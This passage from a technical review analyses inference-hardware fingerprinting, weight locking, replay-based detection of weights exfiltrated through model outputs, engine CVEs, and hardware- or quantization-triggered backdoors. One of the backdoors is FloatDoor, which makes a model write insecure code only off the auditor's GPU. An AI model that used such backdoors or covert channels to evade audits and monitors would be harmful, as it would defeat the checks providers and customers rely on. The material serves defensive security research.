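| Memory | State of the memory cells at power-on | A single chip, if the owner wants | More than 2^256 |

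A lock is weaker when several cards share a fingerprint, because any of them can unlock the model. The RTX 8000, a workstation card, had the same clock fingerprint as the RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card. The RTX 3090 and RTX A6000 also shared a fingerprint, so a thief could run a model locked to the RTX A6000 on an RTX 3090.

The numerical fingerprint uses the same rounding differences that identify a service's configuration. Part of the paper suggests that the fingerprint could identify an individual device, but in the researchers' test it was the same for every GPU of one model with the same framework version. Anyone who owned or rented that card could compute the key, and Cankaya's GPU emulator suggests that a thief may not need the card.

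A thief who does not know the fingerprint can try every possibility. Each attempt on a small image classifier took about 0.3 seconds of processor time with ordinary encryption, so trying all 2^20 clock fingerprints would take

0.3 × 1,048,576 ≈ 315,000 seconds,

or 3.6 days on one processor. Clifford and colleagues make guessing more expensive by transforming the weights before encryption, so that a wrong key also produces weights that look plausible. The thief then has to run the model to test each key, which took 1.3 seconds per attempt on the small classifier and would take much longer on a large model.

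Identifying the provider's GPU from the model's answers helps less if the thief knows which GPUs exist. Only a few dozen are likely candidates, so the thief can measure each one's fingerprint and try those keys instead of a million. Identifying the GPU would reduce those few dozen attempts to one, which would save some rental costs but would not determine whether the theft succeeds. It would not help against a lock based on a single chip's memory, because the model's answers do not reveal that memory's fingerprint.

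A numerical lock can also shut out its owner, since a software update may change the fingerprint. Every hard lock must decrypt the weights before the model can run, so it does not protect against an intruder who can read the authorised machine's memory. Clifford and colleagues state that none of their locks provides security on its own.

They also propose soft locks, which let the model run anywhere but make it slow or inaccurate on unauthorised hardware. For example, the owner can fine-tune a model to work in FP16 and fail in INT8. The training minimises

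loss(FP16) + λ · (ε − loss(INT8))²,

where ε is a high target for the error in INT8 and λ sets how much that target counts. On one image classifier, accuracy was 90% in FP16 and 62 points lower in INT8. A thief could no longer save memory by quantizing the copy, but could still run it in FP16. Retraining removed some of the soft locks, and adding random noise to the weights sometimes did too. Inferring the provider's number format would make no difference, because the stolen file already shows it.

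### Catching weights hidden in answers

A thief who controls a provider's server could hide the model's weights in ordinary answers by encoding the data in the choice between plausible tokens. The provider cannot close this channel because it has to let answers out. As a defence, Rinberg and colleagues propose recording every prompt, answer and sampling seed, then replaying a random selection on a separate, trusted server.

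Replay limits how much information each token can carry. With the seed fixed, the trusted server can calculate which tokens rounding differences could plausibly have produced. If the server would accept any of n tokens at a position, a thief can send at most log₂(n) bits there without being detected. That is zero bits when only one token is acceptable and one bit when two are, compared with about 16 bits for a free choice from the whole vocabulary.

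The scheme scores each token's plausibility with a version of Token-DiFR and checks its rank among the raw logits. It labels a token "dangerous" if the token is implausible under the seed and ranks outside, for example, the top eight. An implausible token within the top eight is only "suspicious" and can carry at most log₂(8) = 3 bits. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the scheme limited the hidden data to less than 0.5% of what an unrestricted thief could send.

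The paper applies this to a 1 TB model and a provider that sends out "1000Gb" of traffic a day, and concludes that the theft would take over 200 days instead of about one. Read as gigabits, 1,000 Gb is only 125 GB, and the theft would take eight days even without the defence. The figures work if the unit is gigabytes, which also fits the terabyte of text a day that the paper assumes elsewhere:

1,000 GB / (0.005 × 1,000 GB per day) = 200 days.

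The false positive rate is also stated inconsistently, as below 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract but 10⁻²% (0.01%) in the list of contributions. The plots measure wrongly flagged tokens in percent, which supports the smaller figure. At 0.01% per token, an honest 500-token answer has a 1 − 0.9999^500 ≈ 5% chance of containing a false flag, compared with over 99% at 1% per token.

The one-day baseline also overstates the defence's benefit because it assumes the thief fills every answer with raw data, which a simple filter would notice. Natural-looking text can hide only about as much data as the model's ordinary randomness allows. For Qwen3-8B, Karvonen and colleagues measured a cross-entropy of 0.38 on honest answers, which equals about 0.55 bits per token. The table below gives a rough calculation for a terabyte of text a day, at four bytes per token.

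| What the thief does | Bits per token | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Sends raw data with no checks | 16 | 2 days |
| Hides data in natural text, no replay | 0.55 | About 2 months |
| Stays within the 0.5% replay limit | 0.08 | About 13 months |

Replay would therefore slow a careful thief about sevenfold, not 200-fold. The actual slowdown may be larger, since 0.5% is an upper limit that a real thief would struggle to reach.

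This assumes that the intruder cannot alter the logs, control the trusted server, predict which answers the server will check or choose the seeds. The scheme does not cover other routes, such as backups, timing signals or a developer's laptop. Checking a sample of answers is enough to find many leaks. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

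Rinberg and colleagues leave open how to combine the evidence from many answers. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, fill this gap with a sequential test based on e-values, the running scores that Leshin and colleagues used to monitor endpoints. The test uses seven thresholds. For each, it notes whether an answer contains a token that differs from the replay at a point where the replay's two leading candidates were at least that far apart. Honest answers establish a cautious upper estimate, q, of how often this happens. After each new answer, the test multiplies its evidence by

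1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if such a mismatch occurred and 0 if not. The factor λ depends only on earlier answers and cannot exceed 0.5/q. With q = 0.1 and λ = 5, an answer with a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, while one without it halves the evidence. The test raises an alarm when the average over the seven thresholds reaches 200. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts, provided the honest traffic stays like the traffic used to set q.

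When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues applied the earlier scheme with an alarm at the first dangerous token, it raised a false alarm in 98 to 100% of honest runs of 250 answers. This is consistent with a false-flag rate of about 0.01% per token, since 250 answers from the smallest model contain roughly 52,000 tokens and would yield about five false flags. The earlier scheme also missed every attack by a thief who did not know the seed, because all the altered tokens ranked near the top. The sequential test caught all of those attacks, usually within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms.

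A thief who knows the seed is harder to catch because they can limit their token changes to near ties, where ordinary rounding differences can also change the token.

| Model | Hidden bits per token | Attacks caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

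The test did badly on OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, both mixture-of-experts models, because their honest answers more often differed from the replay at points that were not near ties. At 0.03 bits per token, sending 1 TB would still take almost three years under the assumptions above and involve far more than 250 answers. But longer monitoring would help only if the leak pushed the mismatch rate above the estimate for honest traffic.

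Knowing the configuration mainly helps the defender here. A thief can hide behind rounding differences, but replaying answers on the same GPU and software makes this harder, as in the earlier checks on precision. The owner and an intruder who controls the server both already know the hardware, so neither has to infer it from the answers. The owner has to recalibrate the test after changing the GPU, engine or number format, or it may mistake the change for a theft.

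Slowing the leak does not protect small secrets. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a thief might copy an encrypted backup of the weights by another route and then need to leak only the key. At 0.01 bits per token, a 256-bit key would leak in about 25,000 tokens, or about 50 answers of 500 tokens each.

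## Judging what the configuration gives an attacker on the service

Knowing the serving configuration helps a little with two kinds of attack, but both also require other access. An attacker who steals weights by hiding them in a service's answers must first control one of its servers, for example by exploiting a security flaw in the inference engine. Other attackers tamper with a model before the provider installs it, so that it misbehaves only on a certain chip or in a certain number format.

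### Known flaws in the engine

Public catalogues list software flaws under CVE numbers, usually with the versions they affect, so an attacker who knows the engine can look up flaws that might work against it. Wimbauer and colleagues therefore call identifying the engine the first step toward a breach. The engine is also the easiest component to identify with their method. With greedy decoding, they needed about 10 prompts to identify it, compared with nearly 100 for the attention kernel and GPU. When the service sampled its answers, they still identified the engine with an average accuracy of 76 to 80%.

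They cite three flaws from 2026 that let an attacker run code on the provider's server. Debian's *CVE-2026-22778* describes one in vLLM's handling of images and video. An error message reveals a memory address, which cuts the guesses needed to get past a standard memory protection from 4 billion to about 8. A separate flaw in the video decoder then lets the attacker run code. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates it critical because the attacker needs no account and no action by a user. But GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes the attack only for servers that run a video model.

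An attacker can exploit the other two flaws only if the operator loads a malicious model. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27893* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, vLLM could run code from a model's repository even after the operator had forbidden it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026) describes a flaw in SGLang that let a model file run code through its chat template. The SGLang project had not responded when the flaw became public on 20 April, but Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* reports that the project accepted a fix nine days later.

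More flaws followed in July, when CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published six in SGLang. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) listed another critical one. The same month, Ferris's *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (2026) described a way to exhaust a vLLM server's memory, and The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported a flaw in an add-on that stores cached results for engines such as vLLM.

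| Flaw | Software | What else the attacker needs | Affected versions | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-22778, February | vLLM | A server running a video model | 0.8.3 to before 0.14.1 | 0.14.1 |
| CVE-2026-27893, March | vLLM | An operator who loads a malicious model | 0.10.1 to before 0.18.0 | 0.18.0 |
| CVE-2026-5760, April | SGLang | An operator who loads a malicious model | Before 0.5.11 | 0.5.11 |
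| Six flaws, July | SGLang | For most, network access but no login | Not listed | None at publication |
| CVE-2026-111391, October | SGLang | Remote access | 0.5.10 to 0.5.22 | Not listed |
| CVE-2026-116177, October | vLLM | A server running a Nemotron-VL model | 0.10.2 to 0.24.x | 0.25.0 |
| CVE-2026-105192, October | LMCache | Network access to the cache server | Not listed | None when reported |

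An engine's name does not reveal its version. Wimbauer and colleagues ran only one version of each engine, so their results do not show whether a classifier could tell versions apart. They ran vLLM 0.15.0, which had the fix for the video flaw but not the one for malicious repositories. An attacker who identified it as vLLM would still not have known which of the two attacks might work. A new version can bring new kernels that round differently, so versions may well produce detectably different outputs too. But the attacker would need a reference system for each release, and vLLM went from 0.14 to 0.25 between February and October.

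The engine's name also doesn't show which add-ons are in use. For two of the three vLLM flaws, the type of model matters as much as the engine. Providers advertise their models, so an attacker can find the type in the price list. Some weaknesses also affect more than one engine. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the chat-template problem had also appeared in llama_cpp_python, a package for running models on ordinary computers, and in vLLM.

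An attacker could try every known exploit without identifying the engine, but identifying it first would mean fewer failed attempts for the provider to notice. Identification might be more useful to an attacker who has fingerprinted many services in advance, because they would have a list of targets ready on the day a new flaw appeared.

The July flaws are the best argument that the engine matters to security. One of them lets an outsider copy all of the model's weights if the operator has set no access keys, which would be far more useful to a thief than anything the rounding errors reveal. CERT/CC had been unable to coordinate a fix with the maintainers, so it recommended closing the affected interfaces to untrusted networks, separating the server from other systems, changing one unsafe default and turning off unused functions, none of which involves hiding which engine the server runs.

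An intruder broke into NEAR AI, a company that serves open models, through SGLang on 8 November 2026. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder ran code on one inference server and moved from there into other systems. They downloaded the account details of about 100 users and took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents. They could also have read the requests the server was processing that day, including confidential ones. NEAR AI handles confidential requests inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware that hides data from whoever operates the machine. The environment did not protect these requests from the intruder because SGLang itself ran inside it.

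Nobody needed to fingerprint this service, because NEAR AI publishes the code, dependencies and deployment settings of its confidential service so that customers can verify them. It continued to do so after the breach. There is no evidence that the intruder used this information. *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported two days later that the company had not given a CVE number or the affected versions. If the flaw was new, an attacker could not have found it in a public catalogue, even with the exact version number.

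### Models that misbehave only on chosen hardware

An attacker who can alter a model before the provider installs it can use rounding differences to make the model's output depend on the hardware. Möller and colleagues did this with image classifiers. In their scenario, the attacker uploads an altered model to a public site, and the victim tests it on one kind of GPU but serves it on another. The alteration moves the border between two labels up to an image the attacker chose, which makes that image a boundary input. The image gets its correct label during testing and a wrong one in production.

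The researchers tried this on three common networks and every pair of five Nvidia GPUs, 100 times per pair, with a new image each time. It worked in over 94% of runs for nearly all pairs. The exception was the A100 and its virtualised slice on the one network where they match exactly, so the attacker had no difference to exploit. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original accuracy, so a benchmark would barely have shown the change.

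Higher precision did not prevent the attack. In FP32, the average success rate was still 94 to 98% on a vision transformer, the network where the attack worked least well. This is a little surprising because FP32 removed nearly all the divergence between GPUs in Yuan and colleagues' experiments with language models. But near ties occurred by chance in those experiments, while the attacker can create one by moving the image so close to the border that a very small rounding difference changes the classification.

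The attack is narrow, though, because each altered model misreads only one or a few chosen images. The success rate stayed above 50% for up to four images, but the attack was ineffective on larger sets. For most combinations of model and GPU, at least 90% of runs produced a model that failed on a single GPU and stayed correct on all the others. That rate fell to between 64 and 69% for the vision transformer on three of the GPUs.

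*FLOATDOOR* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to language models, with a version that works on any prompt. One part of the alteration amplifies the small internal differences between platforms into a clear signal, and another makes the answer depend on that signal. The attacker has to know which model the victim will serve, be able to change its stored weights, and have access to the target platform and at least one other.

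In the simpler of two demonstrations, Qwen3-4B started each answer with an invisible character that depended on the platform.

| Platforms the model had to tell apart | Correct character |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 and A100 | 99% |
| Amazon Graviton, Google TPU and Nvidia H200 | 98% |
| Nvidia H200 and Alibaba Yitian-710 | 96% |
| Nvidia H200, A100 and DGX Spark | 95% |
| Nvidia H200 and H100 | 92% |

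A user would notice nothing, but anyone who examined the returned characters could usually identify the platform from a single answer. The publisher of an open model could use this to find out which services run it on which of the chosen platforms, without the hundred or so prompts needed to fingerprint an unaltered model.

In the other, more harmful demonstration, Loose and colleagues altered Qwen3-8B to write insecure code on an A100 and ordinary code on an H200, which represented the auditor's machine. They gave it difficult Python tasks on which even an unaltered model sometimes makes security mistakes, then checked its code with CodeQL, which searches for vulnerabilities. The model wrote vulnerable code in 49.0% of cases on the A100 and 15.7% on the H200, compared with 11.8% before it was altered. Its scores on two general benchmarks changed by less than two points.

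### What an audit on one platform is worth

Because of the gap between the two machines, an auditor needs far more testing on the H200 than on the A100. If the auditor knows the 11.8% rate, accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing the tampering, about 10 independent tasks are enough on the A100. On the H200, where the rate is only 3.9 points higher than it should be, the auditor needs about 460. A routine safety test with 50 coding tasks would therefore almost certainly detect the tampering on the A100 but probably miss it on the H200.

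A safety test on one platform is weak evidence about another if an attacker may have altered the weights. A provider that serves a model on several kinds of chip, as Anthropic does, would have to repeat the tests on each. Comparing the downloaded files with a hash from the original developer rules out tampering on the way, but it doesn't protect against a backdoor that the developer built in.

Loose and colleagues also measured how many platforms an attacker could tell apart. They ran unaltered Qwen3-4B in BF16 on 23 platforms, including Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs, Apple chips and ordinary server processors, and compared the model's internal values after every layer. Only two of the 253 pairs of platforms matched at every layer, one made up of Intel Xeon processors and the other of AMD EPYC processors. All four chips lack BF16 circuits and emulate the format with FP32 arithmetic. Alibaba's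 Yitian-710 and Amazon's Graviton 4, which both use Arm's Neoverse designs, differed only slightly.

Most platforms already differed after the first layer, and the differences grew with each later layer. Software explains part of this, because some platforms ran vLLM and others Hugging Face Transformers. Which part of the chip did the computation also mattered. Four Apple chips from three generations gave identical results on their ordinary processor cores, but all four differed on their built-in GPUs.

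The map shows what an altered model could detect from the inside, which is much more than a customer can see. An outsider who sees only text depends on near ties, so the 251 distinguishable pairs do not mean that anyone could identify these platforms from ordinary answers.

### How well the defences work

Both groups tried to disable their own backdoors. The first three rows below give results for the image classifiers, in the order vision transformer, ResNet and EfficientNet. The other rows are for FloatDoor's invisible characters on an H200 and an H100.

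| Defence | Share of the attack that still worked |
|---|---|
| One step of further training on clean images | 6.0%, 0.3%, 0% |
| Running an FP32 model in mixed precision | About 25%, 10%, 20% |
| Changing the batch size | Anywhere from about 0 to nearly 100% |
| Setting the smallest 10% of weights to zero | 0% |
| Running the model in FP32 | 0% |
| Adding mild random noise to the weights | 38 to 65%, with large differences between trials |

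Changing the weights slightly is the best defense, probably because the backdoor relies on a precise pattern of rounding that almost any retraining or pruning disturbs. Pruning 10% of the weights or switching to FP32 changed FloatDoor's benchmark scores by at most half a point. Noise strong enough to remove the backdoor completely also ruined the model. Möller and colleagues recommend further training as a defense against their attack and warn against relying on batching or mixed precision. Their backdoors similarly survived moderate noise on the input image but failed under stronger noise.

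The zeros in the FloatDoor results are less reassuring than they look. Loose and colleagues tested the defences only on the invisible characters, so nobody has shown that pruning stops the insecure code. Their score also counts an attack as successful only when each platform produces its own assigned character. If pruning made both platforms produce the same character, the score would be zero even though the model still contained the added behaviour. In the code version, a similar failure might make the model write insecure code on every platform, which would be easy to find because the auditor's machine would produce it too.

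Neither group tested an attacker who expects these defences and builds a backdoor to survive them. FP32 seems the most likely to fail, because the image backdoors worked in FP32 when the researchers designed them for it. It also costs more to run, as a later section discusses. Pruning may work better against such an attacker, because a provider can choose how much to prune and keep the amount secret.

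A provider that alters the weights in this way should tell its customers, because their replay tests compare the service with the original release. A pruned model could fail those tests and look like a covert downgrade.

### Tampering that depends on the number format

Quantization can also trigger hidden behavior in a model. Many slightly different models become the same model when quantized, so an attacker can prepare one that behaves well in full precision and badly once somebody quantizes it. The sabotaged models in *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level*, described in an earlier section, worked this way. Loose and colleagues trace such attacks to 2021 and also cite a 2025 attack by Simin Chen and colleagues, in which the model starts behaving maliciously when a compiler prepares it for the provider's hardware.

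To use quantization as a switch, the attacker needs to guess the number format and probably the quantization method, but the GPU matters much less. The defence is also simpler, because a provider can run its safety tests on the exact quantized file it will serve. The danger is greater for a customer who tests the published BF16 model and then uses a service that secretly runs it in 4 bits. The checks on promised precision described earlier therefore help with security as well as value for money.

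Memory faults, by contrast, can change a model that is already running. Repeatedly reading the same rows of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. Möller and colleagues cite Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), who used Rowhammer to plant a backdoor in a neural network by flipping a single bit. Whether an attacker could do this in GPU memory depends on the card, particularly its type of memory chip and whether error correction, which repairs single flipped bits, is switched on.

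The number format affects how much damage a single bit flip can do. The table shows how one flip changes a weight of 0.02. The flipped bit is the top bit in INT8 and the first bit after the sign bit in the other formats. The INT8 row assumes that the largest weight in the group is 0.1.

| Format | Weight after the flip |
|---|---|
| BF16 | About 7 × 10^36 |
| FP16 | About 1,300 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | About 5 |
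| INT8 | About −0.08 |

A single enormous weight can ruin every answer, while a weight of −0.08 would probably have no noticeable effect among billions of others. INT8 models are still vulnerable because their scale factors are usually floating-point numbers, and one bit flip in a scale factor would change a whole group of weights.

Rowhammer requires the attacker to run a program on the same machine as the model. Someone who only sends prompts cannot do that, and someone who shares the GPU can normally look up the card's name. Hiding the name from customers would make no difference to either of them.

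### How much secrecy helps

A provider might conclude that it should keep its configuration secret. The benefit depends on what the attacker lacks.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs first | What knowing the configuration adds |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the engine | A way to reach the flawed function, or an operator who loads a malicious model | Fewer failed attempts |
| Hardware-triggered backdoor | The ability to alter the weights before deployment | The right GPU to target |
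| Quantization-triggered tampering | The ability to alter the weights before deployment | The right format to target |
| Memory fault | A program running on the same machine | Very little |

Keeping the configuration secret would help most against a backdoor aimed at one provider. If five GPUs are equally likely, an attacker who has to guess picks the right one a fifth of the time. But FloatDoor's marker version could handle three platforms at once, so an attacker might cover several candidates with one model. An attacker who uploads a model for anyone to download can target a common GPU without identifying a provider.

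Keeping the auditor's hardware secret may be more useful than keeping the provider's secret. These backdoors evade an audit only if they stay inactive on the machine that runs the tests, and Loose and colleagues trained theirs with examples from both the target and the auditor's GPU. They did not report how the insecure-code model behaves on a third GPU. An attacker would find it hard to plan for an auditor who tests on the GPU that will serve the model and on one or two others chosen at random. The auditor would need to know the provider's configuration, which is a reason for the provider to disclose it, at least in confidence.

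Many configurations are hardly secret. Anthropic has named the three kinds of chip it uses, OpenRouter lists the number format of many endpoints, and NEAR AI publishes its whole confidential-computing setup. If the service runs an open model on a common engine, an outsider can work out much of the rest from the text the model generates. A provider that relies on secrecy could therefore lose that protection without noticing.

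Keeping the engine and its version secret might still help briefly when a flaw becomes public before its fix, as happened with SGLang in July. In the days or weeks before the fix arrives, a service that attackers cannot easily recognise may escape the first automated attempts. But an attacker who tries the exploit on every service would still reach it, so the operator has to close the affected interfaces anyway.

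## Choosing what to hide, what to fix and what to prove

A provider can hide the numerical traces in its answers, change its arithmetic to remove them, or prove what it runs so nobody has to infer it. Hiding the traces is easiest, but it usually hurts honest customers at least as much as attackers.

### Withholding, rounding and adding noise

A provider can withhold log probabilities at no cost. Doing so defeats the method of Zhang and colleagues, which needs them, but not that of Wimbauer and colleagues, which uses only text. Customers lose log probability tracking, the cheapest way to notice a change in the service, but those who have the weights can still replay answers at temperature zero.

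A provider might round the log probabilities instead. Suppose moving to another GPU shifts a typical log probability by 0.063, the median shift that Cooper and colleagues found in the gap between the top two tokens. If the provider rounds to the nearest 0.1, the shift changes the printed value about 63% of the time. Rounding to whole numbers lowers this to about 6%, but an investigator who collects 20 values for each of 1,000 tokens would still see about 1,260 changed values. Whole numbers would also be too coarse for most customers, because raising a log probability by 1 multiplies the probability by 2.7.

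Zhang and colleagues suggest flipping random bits in the scores, which takes very little computing, but they did not test this. The effect depends on which bits the provider flips. In a log probability of −0.75 stored in FP32, flipping the ten lowest bits changes the value by at most 0.00006, far too little to mask a shift of 0.063. Flipping the highest fraction bit instead changes −0.75 to −0.5, so a token with a probability of 47% appears to have 61%.

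An investigator can also average noise away. If the provider adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a shift of 0.063 becomes three standard errors wide after

(3 × 0.5 / 0.063)² ≈ 570

one-token requests. The provider could return the same noise whenever a prompt repeats, but the investigator could then vary the prompts and use reference systems to predict the shift for each.

Wimbauer and colleagues propose adding noise to the model's weights or input to counter text-only identification. They did not measure this either, but they reason that the noise would have to be strong enough to flip the answers to several yes/no questions that the model otherwise answers consistently. They consider this acceptable for most everyday uses but perhaps not for medical decisions or safety-critical control.

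The closest evidence is the backdoor of Loose and colleagues. Adding noise to the weights removed it completely only when the noise also ruined the model. An ordinary hardware trace may be even harder to remove, because it doesn't depend on such a precise pattern of rounding.

The effects also depend on whether the provider adds the noise once or afresh for each request. Adding it once produces a slightly different model whose rounding is consistent. Outsiders could no longer build an exact reference system, but they also couldn't check the service's answers by replaying them against the published weights. Fresh noise would hide more, but answers at temperature zero would no longer be repeatable, and the engine couldn't reuse cached results for a shared system prompt.

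Sampling is the only kind of noise whose effect on identification anyone has measured. A provider could set a minimum temperature above zero, but a low minimum would do little to prevent identification. At temperature 0.3, Wimbauer and colleagues still identified the GPU behind Qwen2.5-7B with 98% accuracy. At 0.9, accuracy fell to 70% for Qwen2.5-7B and 47% for Llama-3.2-3B. They still identified the engine, which interests an attacker most, in 88% and 57% of cases respectively. A minimum temperature would also take repeatable code and tool calls away from customers who need them, and auditors would lose the replay test that works without a shared seed.

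### Limiting queries

Wimbauer and colleagues consider limits on the number and length of prompts the easiest defence to deploy, but they did not test any. In their other results, under greedy decoding, about 10 prompts were enough to identify the engine and as few as 113 were enough to identify everything. This suggests that hiding the engine would require limiting paying customers to fewer than about 10 requests, which no commercial service could do.

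Attackers can also spread their requests over many accounts, a tactic known as a Sybil attack. This works because the classifier needs only the answers, regardless of which account received them. With a limit of 20 requests a day, six accounts could send all 113 prompts in one day. Requiring a verified identity or a deposit makes accounts more expensive, but an attacker could still send all the prompts from one account over six days.

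Limits on prompt length would protect some models more than others. The smallest set of prompts that worked on Qwen3-4B contained more long texts than any other model's set, but the set for Llama-3.2-3B was almost entirely short yes/no questions, which look like ordinary traffic.

Honest auditors need similar numbers of requests. The rank-based test uses 100, and using IRIS to count tells can take several hundred. An auditor who follows the terms of service can't open extra accounts to get around a request limit, so a strict limit could stop the auditor but only delay the attacker.

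### Making one machine agree with itself

Batch-invariant kernels give a request the same result regardless of how many others share its batch. Cooper and colleagues cite a reported slowdown of about 20% in matrix multiplication. They also describe LLM-42, a design with less overhead that generates text at full speed, checks it at intervals against a deterministic replay and rolls back when the two disagree. This slows only the requests that need determinism.

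This kind of determinism makes the hardware easier to identify, because it removes the batch effects that made Wimbauer and colleagues' method less accurate but leaves the differences between chips in place. *BlockLock* (2026), a newer system for reproducible answers, explicitly guarantees identical bits only within one deployment, and treats an A100 and an H100 as different deployments.

For the same reason, auditors can check for exact equality on matching hardware. Cankaya's pass-or-fail replay usually allows the same check without slower kernels, as long as the provider records each batch size.

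### Making different machines agree

Identical results on all hardware would remove the hardware trace. LayerCast, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2025, nearly achieves this for text. It stores weights in BF16 but converts them to FP32 for each calculation, which makes rounding errors so small that they rarely change a token. It needs 34% less memory than a model stored in FP32, but generation is slow because the chip must read FP32 copies of the weights at every step.

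In September 2026, Cooper and colleagues introduced ReproFuse, which removes most of the remaining differences. It reads the weights in BF16 and converts them inside the chip, just before multiplying. It avoids tensor cores, whose rounding varies between generations, and uses the GPU's ordinary FP32 circuits, which follow the IEEE standard. The order of additions in every sum depends only on the shape of the matrices. ReproFuse also skips the usual search for the fastest kernel, because the search's chosen settings matched across all three test GPUs for only three of nine matrix shapes.

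The table compares the methods on an A100, an L40S and an H100. The last two columns give the share of positions where two GPUs agreed on every bit.

| Method | Problems with different text on at least two GPUs | A100 and L40S | H100 and another GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BF16 | 31–100% | Not reported | Not reported |
| LayerCast | 0–0.5% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| ReproFuse | 0–0.08% | 98.4% | 9.6% |

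LayerCast therefore hides the GPU well from someone who sees only text, but not from someone who sees exact log probabilities. With ReproFuse, the A100 and L40S matched at essentially every position on two of the three models, so they nearly form one equivalence class. The H100 falls outside that class because ReproFuse covers only the linear layers, and the attention kernel still differs on that chip. That difference changed only one of 381,426 text tokens on the school mathematics problems.

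ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but this doesn't show how it compares with ordinary serving. Without tensor cores, the chip has far less computing power. By the paper's figures, the H100 can do about 26 FP32 operations in the time it takes to read one byte of weights, and a batch of M requests needs about M operations per byte. At a batch size of 256, the linear layers would take roughly ten times as long as reading the weights, while tensor cores could compute them as fast as the weights are read. A busy service is unlikely to accept that slowdown.

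Dropping floating-point arithmetic may slow the model less. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) converts a model into one that uses only whole numbers. Adding whole numbers requires no rounding, so the order of addition does not matter, and any chip that calculates correctly should return the same tokens. On one GPU, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B generated text as fast as an FP8 version for a single user and at 79% of its speed for 32 users. It was less accurate than the BF16 original, scoring 81.8% rather than 83.2% on the MMLU knowledge test, and chose a different greedy token at 13.7% of positions.

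If a provider adopted either approach, outsiders could still tell from its answers that it had done so and which number format it uses, but not which chip. Auditors could replay the answers exactly on whatever hardware they own. Of these defences, only fixing the arithmetic both hinders the attacker and helps the customer.

### Attestation

With attestation, the hardware signs a statement about the configuration, so customers don't have to infer it. A GPU with confidential computing, such as the H100, has a secret key built in at the factory. When the machine starts, it records hashes of the firmware and software it loads. On request, it signs those hashes together with a random number the customer chose, so the provider cannot reuse an old statement. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the expected ones.

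A valid attestation statement proves that a genuine chip of a given type loaded specific software. It proves the number format only if the recorded software includes the weights or a hash of them. It applies to a particular answer only if the attested software signs that answer, since a provider could otherwise attest one machine and serve customers from another. It also doesn't prove that the software is secure, as the breach at NEAR AI showed.

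Attestation identifies the chip and the exact software version, which text-only fingerprinting has not been shown to do. But it identifies the software by a hash, which is useful to customers only if the provider publishes the code behind it or an auditor vouches for it.

Customers also have to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware. Song adds that the method depends on particular confidential-computing GPUs and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Nvidia's own paper on the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its guarantees. The same article describes a 2025 design, which Anthropic and Pattern Labs called a sketch, in which a server releases decryption keys only to machines whose recorded software matches the expected version.

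In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing under $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD machines, including keys that sign attestations, and showed that someone with such a signing key could make work on an unprotected Nvidia GPU appear protected. An outside hacker would find it hard to attach the device, but the provider has physical access to its servers. Attestation is therefore weakest against a provider willing to tamper with its own servers, even though the provider's honesty is what the customer wants to check.

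### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The provider can then prove that the committed model generated a given answer, and if the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) also mentions that such proofs might help check that companies comply with rules on the pace of AI development.

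These proofs used to be far too slow. According to *DiFR*, the 2024 system zkLLM needed 986 seconds to commit to a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and 803 seconds to prove one forward pass. *DiFR* repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days, which assumes one pass per token. That seems much too high, because a prover can process a finished answer in a single pass. Solberg's comparison of per-token speeds implies that zkLLM's 803 seconds covered about 2,000 tokens. If so, proving the answer would take about 13 minutes.

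Three systems from November 2026 are faster or more practical. Anthropic's FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. *Sable* proves answers from Solberg's whole-number models. Song's FlashProve-Next checks random samples of the ordinary floating-point computation.

| System | Model | Published proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama, 13 billion parameters | 803 s per forward pass | Yes |
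| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 4-bit | About 111 tokens per second on one H100 | Yes |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 s per proof | Designed to, but the formal argument for this version is unfinished |

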